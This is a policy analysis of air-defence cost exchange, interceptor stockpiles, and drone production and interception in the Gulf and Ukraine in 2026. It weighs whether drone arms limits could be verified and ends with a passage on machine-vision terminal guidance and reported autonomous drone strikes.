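Wes Rumbaugh argues in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* that the cost of an interception should be compared with the value of whatever the attack might have destroyed, not with the cost of the attacking weapon. An interceptor will usually cost more than a simple attacking weapon because it has to catch a fast or manoeuvring target. A captain also can't always choose the cheapest option. Short-range missiles protect only the ship that carries them, and a ship escorting merchant vessels has to cover a wider area. It can fire only the missiles it loaded in port, which the Navy chooses with the most dangerous threats in mind.

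If a $2 billion destroyer fires two $4 million missiles at a drone, it spends 0.4 percent of its own cost. The shots are worth the money if they reduce the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.4 percentage points. However, a single drone is more likely to damage a destroyer than to sink it. If a hit would cost $100 million to repair, the missiles would have to reduce the chance of a hit by more than 8 percentage points to be worth firing. Both calculations leave out the lives of the crew, and counting them would make the case for firing much stronger.

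A cheaper defence may also carry more risk. Rumbaugh describes how the destroyer USS Gravely used its rapid-fire gun against a Houthi cruise missile. The ammunition probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of the ship. If the gun would fail one time in 20, and a failure meant losing the ship, the expected loss from relying on the gun alone would be $100 million. It would be well worth spending $8 million to stop the missile farther out.

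This is a convincing argument for a single decision to fire, but a campaign consists of many such decisions. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones, one after another, at a total cost of $3.5 million. Firing two missiles at each would take 200 missiles and cost $800 million. A destroyer of the Gravely's class has fewer than 100 launch cells, so it would run out of missiles before the attack was half over, even if every shot had been worth firing. Rumbaugh accepts this point, writing that the United States cannot "play catch" with Houthi missiles over the long term, and that air defence gives it time to end the threat in some other way.

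At $35,000 each, the 541 Iranian drones in Grieco's figures cost about $19 million. The 35 that got past the UAE's defences therefore cost Iran about $540,000 each, including the price of the drones that failed. One of America's stealthy air-launched cruise missiles costs up to $2 million, according to Horowitz and Schwartz. Not every drone that got through hit something valuable, but Iran could lose more than nine in ten and still pay less for each one that did get through than the United States pays for one such missile.

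Mistakes add costs that neither method includes. Kuwaiti air defences misidentified and shot down three American F-15Es in the first week of March. Bondar sees this as a sign of how hard it is to keep track of aircraft when many drones are in the air.

### Stocks that take years to rebuild

The United States can afford the missiles but has much more trouble replacing them quickly. It had about 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. By late July, CSIS analysts estimated that 759 to 827 Patriots remained, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The analysts estimated that 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors were left, down from 452 before the war.

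Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover, and the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6 stocks about two. Lockheed Martin makes around 650 of the newest Patriot missiles a year, and about half go to other countries. The United States received just 172 of them in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap*.

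The Pentagon has signed contracts to more than triple Patriot missile production by the end of 2030, but some bottlenecks are far down the supply chain. Each missile takes about two years to make. Its rocket motor needs a heat-resistant rayon fabric that only one company, France's ArianeGroup, supplies to American manufacturers. The Jerusalem Post's *Critical rayon shortage threatens US Patriot missile production* reports that a planned American factory will not open until around 2030.

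Cheap interceptors do not have this problem. Ukraine's defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 interceptor drones a day in December 2025, which is more than the number of new Patriot missiles Lockheed Martin makes in a year. However, interceptor drones cannot stop ballistic missiles. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD for that task. A perfect defence against Shaheds would therefore have saved only a small part of the missiles the coalition used.

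The shortage has had political effects. When Washington paused its strikes in July, Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) noted reports that worries about munitions were restraining plans to escalate. Ukraine, which depends on Patriots to stop Russian ballistic missiles, has had batteries with no interceptors to fire, and Taiwan is still waiting for weapons it ordered. After the first phase of the war with Iran, Cancian and Park nevertheless judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of that war. They worried more that a war with China could start before stocks recover. Cancian traces the shortage partly to the years after the Cold War, when the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of leading contractors fell from 51 to 5.

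These estimates are somewhat relevant to verification. The size of the American stockpile is secret, but analysts can estimate it within a fairly narrow range from budget documents, production rates and delivery schedules. The US government also announces the foreign sales it approves. Hoffmann used these announcements to estimate that Saudi Arabia may have bought up to 1,800 Patriots, Qatar 1,000 and the UAE 900. Iran publishes no comparable records for the Shahed. A drone that several factories can assemble from commercial parts leaves a much smaller paper trail than an expensive missile made in one place for a few known customers.

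But even a country with an open budget might refuse to let inspectors count its remaining interceptors. *The Economist* points out that missile-defence stocks are among the most closely guarded secrets, because an attacker who knows them can tell how well its strikes are working. Coe and Vaynman's problem therefore applies to defensive weapons too. An inspector who confirmed that the UAE had kept to a limit on interceptors would also learn how many more missiles it would take to exhaust them.

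### Buying cheap weapons after the war began

The war has pushed the United States towards cheap weapons for both attack and defence. On the first day of the war, US forces used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that copies the Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026). It is also buying small attack drones through the Drone Dominance Program.

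Cheap defence has been slower to arrive. The United States sent thousands of Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East after the war began, but Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* could not establish whether anyone had used them. The Pentagon had spent more than $1 billion in one year on research into lasers and similar weapons, meant to cost about $3 a shot, but had not solved the problem.

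In 2023 Germany and the United States bought 75 Gepards from Jordan and Qatar for Ukraine. These older armoured vehicles have radar-guided anti-aircraft guns, and Hoffmann thinks Jordan and Qatar could have made good use of them in 2026. He recommends aircraft as the first layer of defence, preferably cheap uncrewed ones, with inexpensive short-range weapons around the most important sites. Because short-range weapons protect only a small area, a government must still choose which sites to defend.

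Defenders face obstacles besides price. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) argues that the problem is much larger than "a simple cost-exchange calculation", because different services and countries need to share data so that any of them can fire at a target another has found. Ukraine's interceptor drones work as well as they do partly because trained crews and a wide network of sensors direct them, so a state that bought only the drones would get much less for its money.

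More than a year before the war, Horowitz and Schwartz had argued for a mix of cheap and exquisite weapons. In their data on eight military technologies, the United States has led in quality since at least the late 1980s, and their statistical analysis suggests that this lead discouraged some rivals from trying to match it. Many looked for other ways to fight. Iran, which had no modern air force, built drones. The United States would lose an advantage if it abandoned exquisite systems, but relying on them alone leaves it exposed to rivals that have stopped competing on quality. In their proposal, cheap weapons would overwhelm a defence while stealthy ones destroyed the main target.

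The Gulf campaign supports this argument, at least for defence. The coalition needed Patriots for ballistic missiles and something far cheaper for drones, and neither could replace the other. The campaign is weaker evidence for buying attack drones in bulk. Iran's drones were useful largely because its opponents were not ready for them, and Small Wars Journal warns against jumping "headfirst into a drone-heavy strategy" while money and factory capacity are limited. The Pentagon has not really had to choose between cheap and exquisite weapons. It asked for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget and another $21 billion to cover the war, and much of this would go on exquisite missiles.

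### Would these states agree to a limit?

A general cap on small drones looks unlikely. States now need cheap mass to stop attacks by cheap mass, and the defensive weapons can be hard to tell apart from the offensive ones. Some of Ukraine's interceptors are FPV drones, which pilots steer into aircraft much as they would steer them into a truck. A treaty that counted both kinds would limit defence as well as attack, but if it exempted interceptors, a party could build attack drones and call them interceptors.

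Long-range attack drones are a more promising subject for arms control. A Shahed is much larger than an interceptor drone, so inspectors could tell them apart, and the Gulf states have an obvious interest in seeing fewer attack drones. But Iran has little reason to agree to limits, because it has no modern air force to fall back on and its main opponent has just copied the Shahed.

The cost-exchange ratio makes the bargain more lopsided. If the UAE spends $10 to stop each dollar's worth of drones, then a limit that saves Iran $1 million saves the UAE $10 million. Schelling and Halperin thought that enemies could share an interest in cheaper preparations for war, but here nearly all of the savings would go to one side. The defender would have to offer something else in return, such as relief from sanctions or limits on its own aircraft and missiles, and its savings could justify the concession.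 But as its interceptors get cheaper, it gains less from a deal and will offer less. If it spent only $1 to stop each $7 worth of drones, it might prefer no deal, because the attacks would cost Iran more than the defense cost it.

Restraint in the use of drones has been easier to arrange, though it has not lasted. The Houthis cut back their attacks in January 2025 without giving up any weapons. In July 2026 Iran said it had stopped its attacks because the Americans had stopped theirs, and each government could see whether the other had started again. Attacks on shipping are hard to conceal, because crews report damage and UKMTO, a British naval office, publishes numbered warnings. Proving who was responsible is harder. When something hit a gas tanker in the Strait of Hormuz on December 2, UKMTO confirmed the strike but described the weapon only as an "unknown projectile".

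## Ukraine: drones made by the million

President Volodymyr Zelensky claims that Ukraine builds 10 million drones a year. At that rate, it would take Ukraine a little over two hours to build as many drones as the Gulf states reported shooting down in roughly the first two weeks of Iran's attacks. Most of Ukraine's are FPV drones, which are far smaller and simpler than a Shahed. But a limit on drones would have to cover production on this scale, and outsiders struggle to estimate even roughly how many Ukraine makes.

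### From workshops to 10 million a year

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers rigged camera drones to drop grenades and soldered together attack drones from hobby parts. People were sceptical when Zelensky first promised a million drones a year. By July 2026, he announced that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and said he hoped to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Drones and the Changing Character of War* had estimated that Ukraine could afford 4 million in 2025.

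In June, Zelensky said that Ukraine was due to make about 10 million drones by the end of 2026 and had the capacity to make twice as many, according to bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). The July claim may therefore be the plan for the year restated as a rate of output, and the 20 million has been both a capacity and a target. A late November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, which is compatible with 10 million drones of all kinds.

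Contracts and deliveries are easier to document. In October the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency's contracts for FPV drones in 2026 were already 54 percent above the total for 2025, and that FPV deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold, according to Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026). Powers (2026) covered the announcement under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. A 3.7-fold increase is a rise of 270 percent, and contracts and deliveries both differ from production, because a firm may fail to fill a contract and factories also sell to charities and to units that buy their own drones.

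The agency's online marketplace allows a rough check. It has supplied 20 percent of the drones the agency has bought since July 2025, according to Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence забезпечує постачання 20% безпілотників від Агенції оборонних закупівель*. The armed forces received more than a million drones and other items through it between January and mid-September 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Військо від початку року отримало понад мільйон дронів та іншої техніки* (2026). If most of those items were drones, and the 20 percent refers to units rather than money, the agency has bought roughly 5 million drones or more since July 2025. This supports the claim that Ukraine makes drones by the million but falls well short of confirming 10 million in a year.

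Reports also confuse production with use. In August Zelensky said that Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day and should launch 1,000 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily*). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) describes the same goal as producing 1,000 a day. In November the government planned to double drone supplies and triple its long-range strikes, although Washington had asked it to put the front line first (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*).

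Outsiders can check launch figures more easily than production figures, because the country under attack also counts the drones. The French analyst Clément Molin used statements from both governments to estimate that Ukraine launched 237 long-range drones a day in April. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 in November, or about 528 a day. Ukraine has probably increased its launches since the summer, but Russia also has a motive to exaggerate.

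### What Russia makes

Most figures for Russian drone output come from Ukraine. In January Oleksandr Syrsky, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Lytvyn 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). In October Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000, or about 270 a day. Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, adds that the agency saw the order as a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences.

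The number of launches fits the lower figure better. Owl Insight, an anonymous compiler of official statements, counted 6,421 Russian drones in night attacks on Ukraine during November, an average of 214 a night. Its count should be treated with some caution, because it lists more missiles shot down than launched. Russia may be stockpiling drones, or Syrsky's figure of 1,000 a day may have included smaller types or referred to a later date.

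There is only a lower bound on how many small drones Russia builds or imports. Ukrainian forces neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). If that figure is right and October was typical, Russia loses more than half a million small drones a year to Ukrainian defences alone. To sustain those losses, it must build or import at least that many, plus replacements for the drones that hit something or crash on their own.

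### What an inspector would find

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* mentions one Ukrainian firm that made more than 30,000 drones a month in 2025, when the United States was making 50,000 155 mm artillery shells a month. Even at that rate, making 10 million drones a year would take 28 such firms. Ukraine also relies on many smaller firms. A workshop that assembles FPV drones needs benches, soldering irons and somewhere to test the drones, and from outside it looks like any other light industrial workshop. The motors, cameras and batteries are mostly imported commercial parts, so a delivery of them is weak evidence of what the workshop is making.

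The way the army buys drones encourages rapid design changes. On the marketplace, units choose drones from a catalogue and the procurement agency pays the supplier. If Russian jamming defeats one model, crews can complain to its maker and order another. The maker may respond by changing the radio frequency or antenna, or by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. These changes can take only weeks and may leave the airframe looking much the same. Ukraine also awards units points for their results, and it now offers five times as many for downing a jet-powered drone.

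An inspector would therefore have to visit many sites, and would learn little about the national total from a count at any one of them. A list of permitted models would soon be out of date. The visits would also expose radio frequencies, suppliers and workshop addresses, which an enemy could use. This industry fits Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone well.

Procurement records might be more useful to a verifier than factory visits. A marketplace that logs each order holds much of the information a verifier would want, including who made the drones and how many arrived. But the same records show which brigades have which weapons, so Ukraine would not open them to Russia during the war and would probably hesitate afterwards. The records would also leave out drones that units and charities bought elsewhere.

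Production of long-range drones is easier to observe. Russia makes many of its Shahed-type drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, where the area of the assembly buildings grew by 340 hectares over the year, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Satellite images can reveal growth on that scale and show a verifier which factory to ask about, but they can't show how many drones are inside.

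### Strikes, misses and the rest of the army

In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones accounted for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure's meaning depends on what counts as a strike. Counting every attempt would include drones that missed or lost their signal, while counting only confirmed hits would favour weapons that film their own attacks, a bias also present in the photographs from Nagorno-Karabakh. Both counts might leave out a minefield that forces a column to turn back, or a barrage that keeps infantry in their trenches.

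*Drones and the Changing Character of War* cites reports that FPV drones caused 50 percent of Russia's T-90 tank losses, which would leave half to mines, artillery, missiles and other causes. This gives a different impression from Fedorov's claim, though the reports are older and cover only one type of target.

Reliable figures for misses are scarce. The same article uses an assumed success rate of one in ten to compare FPV drones with the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. For the price of one Javelin, an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones, which would score 13 hits at that rate. The assumption is meant to show that drones are good value even if most of them fail. A single hit from those 130 drones, a success rate below 1 percent, would match a Javelin that never missed. The real rate must vary a great deal with jamming, weather and the crew's skill.

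A high failure rate explains part of the demand for drones. If one in ten succeeds, 10 million drones produce a million hits, and an army that uses them this way needs constant deliveries. A treaty that capped stocks would restrict little during a war, because the army would use most drones soon after receiving them.

Drones have also changed how infantry fight, but armies still need infantry. An army has to concentrate troops to take a position, but concentrated troops attract drones. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* calls this dilemma the "mass effect" and recommends that units stay dispersed, suppress the enemy's drones and gather only briefly for the assault. RBC-Ukraine's report says the sheer number of drones has changed Russian assaults, which once involved groups of 30 to 50 people. Artillery and mines also remain useful, because artillery can fire in fog and high wind that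 keep small drones on the ground, and mines keep working without a crew or a radio link.

Drones have done serious economic damage far from the front. Militarnyi cites a Reuters report that Russian petrol production had fallen to about 80,000 tonnes a day by the end of August, against domestic demand of about 115,000, after Ukrainian attacks on refineries. Russian attacks have killed Ukrainian civilians, whose death toll in October 2026 was 95 percent higher than a year earlier. The year has been the deadliest for civilians since 2022, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Ballistic missiles caused part of that toll.

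### Interceptors and jet drones in 2026

At the start of the year, Russia's main long-range drone was still the propeller-driven Shahed type, and Ukraine was learning to stop it cheaply. Harasym and colleagues report that Ukraine's interceptor drones flew nearly 55 percent more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of May 11–17. Its attacks then declined noticeably, which they take as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage.

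Russia responded with a faster drone. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at less than 200 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 reaches about 500 km/h. If a radar detects a drone 50 km from its target, the defenders have at least 15 minutes to stop the slower type but only 6 minutes to stop the faster one. An interceptor drone built to chase the slower type can't catch a Geran-4 from behind. It has to be in the Geran-4's path already, so the defenders need more launch sites and earlier warning.

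Russia launched around 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that Ukraine intercepted fell. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the change. But *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Syrsky was warning by June 4 that Russia planned to raise the jet-powered share of its attacks to 50 percent. The leadership therefore knew by then, but it may still have started preparing too late, since a new interceptor takes months to develop and build in quantity.

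The table gives Ukrainian figures for the jet drones from June to December. Some figures cover a month, and others cover a day or a week.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | not separately reported |
| July | about 1,500 | not separately reported |
| September 1–26 | more than 2,730 | about 55 percent |
| Attacks reported on September 30 | at least 146 | 84 percent |
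| October | at least 2,688, the number shot down | not separately reported |
| Last full week of November | about 1,100 | 77 percent |
| Early December | not reported | at least 80 percent |

The September total and the 55 percent come from *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). The 84 percent is a record, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026), and shows how far a good day can differ from the monthly average. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones during the week in November. If those were the remaining 23 percent, Russia launched about 1,100 that week.

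Between September and November, Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones rose by 22 percentage points, but the number that got through fell by only about a quarter because Russia was launching about 50% more. At the September pace, some 330 of the roughly 735 jet drones Russia launched each week got past the defences. In the November week, 255 did. Vivdych also reports that about 70 other drones got through that week, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that got through.

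The latest figures are from December 6, when Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrsky's successor as commander-in-chief, said Ukraine was stopping at least 80 percent of jet drones and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary ones. Vivdych's figure for ordinary drones was 91 percent, so Drapatyi may have been describing good days. The official totals for ordinary drones also include decoys, which makes it hard to tell how many armed drones the defences stopped.

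Part of the improvement has been expensive. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones, according to Drapatyi, and Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for them. Russia's new engine has pushed Ukraine back towards the costly interceptions that strained the Gulf states. By September, Ukraine was testing several interceptor drones against the jet drones in combat. Zelensky wants Ukraine to shoot down more than 90 percent of them, as it does with ordinary Shaheds. If the interceptors succeed, Russia will have the same reason to change its drones again as it had in May.

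### A definition could expire within months

If Russia and Ukraine had agreed in May 2026 to limit long-range attack drones, defined as propeller-driven aircraft that fly one way at less than 300 km/h, the treaty would have covered nearly all those then in use. By November, about 44 percent of the drones in Russia's night attacks had jet engines, according to Owl Insight's count, and the treaty would have permitted all of them.

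Raising the speed limit would create another problem, because a fast attack drone is hard to distinguish from a small cruise missile. Ukraine's defence ministry counts the jet-powered Shahed-238 as a drone but the S8000 Banderol, another small, jet-powered one-way weapon, as a cruise missile. In October it reported shooting down 143 Banderols. A treaty that limited drones but not cruise missiles would give both sides a reason to reclassify their drones as cruise missiles.

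Negotiators could instead define the weapon by its capability, for example as any uncrewed aircraft that can carry a certain weight beyond a certain distance. This rule would still apply if a manufacturer changed the engine. But it would also cover many existing cruise missiles, which their owners would be reluctant to limit, and it would leave out short-range FPV drones. It would also be harder to verify, because a designer can replace explosive with fuel in the same airframe. An inspector would need to test the aircraft or closely examine its tanks and warhead. A joint commission could update a technical list every few months, but any party that had just gained an advantage would want to block the update.

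A limit on targets is easier to check than a limit on weapons, because both sides can see a burning power station or refinery, whatever hit it. In September Zelensky said Ukraine would accept a ceasefire on attacks against energy infrastructure if Russia did too. But Russia has since mounted a winter campaign against Ukraine's energy facilities, so ease of checking was evidently not enough to prevent attacks.

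### Factories after a ceasefire

Ukraine and Russia are both building capacity that will still exist when the fighting stops. Ukraine had signed 11 drone agreements with partner states by late September, the latest with Finland, and was preparing a twelfth. Zelensky said the agreements meant more production capacity and funding. The European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion on October 7, and Powers reports that another €15.4 billion of EU defence support available for 2026 was still unspent. Zelensky, citing documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. He was using the documents to argue for more pressure on Moscow, so the figure needs independent support.

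This capacity would let a country break an arms limit quickly. At 10 million a year, Ukraine builds about 27,000 drones a day. If a peace agreement allowed each side a million, a country with no drones could exceed the cap in 37 days at that rate. Inspectors would have to notice the increase, and governments would have to agree on a response, in little more than a month. Inspectors might notice in time if the drones came from a few large plants, but not if they came from hundreds of workshops.

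Some of the capacity would disappear in peacetime, as governments ordered fewer drones and firms that depend on those orders closed or turned to civilian work. But drones become outdated quickly, as both the forces launching Shaheds and those defending against them discovered in 2026, so an army gains little from stockpiling them. It would do better to keep designers employed and production lines ready, and to buy the latest model when it needs one. A cap on stocks would not stop an army from preparing for war in this way.

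Ukraine would be especially reluctant to accept a limit on its capacity to build drones. It has a smaller population than Russia and could not count on foreign missiles arriving in time, so being able to build millions of drones would be one of its main protections against another invasion. Russia could make a similar argument by pointing to Ukraine's long-range drones, which have already reached Russian refineries.

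## Machine-vision guidance: when a cheap drone becomes autonomous

Ukraine can build FPV drones by the million, but an ordinary one needs a pilot from launch to impact and a link to carry the pilot's commands. Pilots are scarce, and jammers can break the link. Ukraine and Russia have both responded by automating parts of the attack with machine vision, software that interprets the picture from the drone's camera. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, dates this effort to mid-2023 at the latest.

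### Why jamming and a shortage of pilots favour autonomy

A radio-controlled drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands in return. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. The connection is most at risk in the last few hundred metres, because valuable targets often have their own jammers and a drone that drops low can lose its signal behind a hill. European Security & Defence points out that large numbers of piloted drones also saturate the control frequencies, so an army can't overcome jamming just by launching more of them.

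A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot. According to *Ukranian Drones*, a New York Times report on the fighting in 2025, almost every short-range attack drone has its own pilot, and the flight to the target often takes more than 20 minutes. One pilot can therefore make about three attacks an hour, which is too slow when many Russian soldiers advance at once. Russia also has a unit, Rubicon, that reportedly exists to find and attack the pilots, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, reports broad agreement among Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat.

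### Who does what in an attack

An attack has roughly six stages. The table shows who usually performs each one, though products differ.

| Stage | Piloted drone | Automated terminal guidance | Fully autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Software, to a place that people set |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Recognise possible targets | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software that highlights objects | Software |
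| Choose one | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Hold the target | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |

With automated terminal guidance, the pilot places a cursor over an object and locks on. The software tracks the object and steers the drone towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. In 2025 Russian jammers stopped two ordinary FPV drones on their way to a warehouse in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator agreed on the building and locked on. The drone lost its connection during the dive but still hit the wall.

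The software flies the drone for only a small part of such a mission. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the Ukrainian Lupynis-10 a top speed of 80 km/h, at which the last 500 metres take about 22 seconds. Terminal guidance helps a great deal with jamming, but it barely shortens the pilot's 20 minutes. It eases the pilot shortage in other ways, because soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less and fewer misses reduce the number of flights needed.

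Other firms are automating the start of the flight. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot launch dozens of drones, send them to an area and leave them hovering until pilots take over for the attack. If an army combined Pasika with terminal guidance, people would only have to search for targets and choose them.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify human control by how closely a person is involved in choosing the target. A person is "in the loop" if they select the target and order the attack, "on the loop" if the software selects targets while they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. A pilot who locks on to a target is in the loop, but once the link fails nobody can call off the attack. Locking on from farther away can lengthen the time during which the attack can't be stopped. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian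 maker of guidance modules, extended its lock range from 400 metres to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At 80 km/h, that lengthens the final run from 18 seconds to 90, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk into the drone's path.

### Prices, hit rates and numbers

Terminal guidance is cheap. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts the price of a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law at about $70, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts it at $100. A Lupynis-10 drone with the module costs about $480, close to the price of similar drones without it. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* says guidance adds 10 percent to the price of the night-vision version.

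Makers claim high hit rates for machine-vision guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 percent to 80 percent, according to preliminary results. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claimed direct hits in more than 70 percent of autonomous attacks. CSIS puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 percent without automation and 70 to 80 percent with it, but some of its interviewees make these systems, so its figures may not be independent. UAS Vision reports that the first ten trial launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. Ten launches are too few to prove much, since a system with a true hit rate of 75 percent would hit every time in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches.

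Outside evidence for the baseline hit rate is better than evidence for the claimed improvement. European Security & Defence, citing research by Jack Watling at the British think tank RUSI, says that around 20 percent of FPV drones reach their targets. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that reporters saw near Kyiv, in which a pilot locked on to a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Nobody was jamming that drone or shooting at it, however. Ukrainian technicians told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The makers could still be right about the average flight, because the software may do better than a novice with a frozen screen even if it does worse than an expert with a clear picture.

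An army has good reason to buy the modules even if the makers greatly exaggerate how well they work. If guidance adds 10 percent to the price of a drone, it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 20 percent to 22 percent. At the claimed hit rate of 80 percent, a $480 guided drone costs $600 per hit, compared with about $2,200 for the unguided version.

Guided drones were still a small minority in 2025. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, said it had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Together these equal about 2 percent of the 4 million drones Ukraine was expected to afford that year. Other firms add to the total. NPR reports that dozens of units now use the Lupynis-10 with guidance. The Kyiv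 Independent calls this kind of targeting fairly standard, but the New York Times found that fully piloted drones were far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds. Many units may have some guided drones but not use them for most attacks.

### From Libya to Zaporizhzhia

Claims that a drone has chosen its own victims go back to the Libyan civil war. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers there. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recounts that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. The manufacturer had advertised an "autonomous hit" capability. The dispute was therefore about whether the drone had chosen its own targets in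 Libya, which neither a brochure nor a photograph of the wreckage could settle. The phrase "remotely engaged" also does not make clear whether a person picked the targets.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test that had taken place two years earlier. According to the drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in what Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls "Terminator mode", and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The claim rests on his word, as nobody has confirmed the deaths and the drones sent back no video. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

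The Jetson Orin is a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. Ukraine has reported finding it in Russia's V2U loitering munition, a version of the Shahed, small Molniya drones and, in August 2026, the S-71 cruise missile. Ukraine's military intelligence said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). This caution is sensible because Ukraine's own Vector reconnaissance drones carry the same computer, and their maker keeps a human operator in charge. The V2U also has a modem that lets a pilot fly it over a mobile phone network, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

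The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a petrol station, where software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall instead. Ukrainian investigators say it had no antenna and that they could read the target list in its code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia identified them as Jetson Orins, but the account of the software comes from the Ukrainian side.

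If that account is correct, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, though its software only chose an object within a petrol station that people had already selected. Part of the technology is old. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, notes that American Tomahawk missiles already navigated by matching images of the ground in the 1980s. The new part is that a cheap drone can look for a type of object instead of flying to a particular spot.

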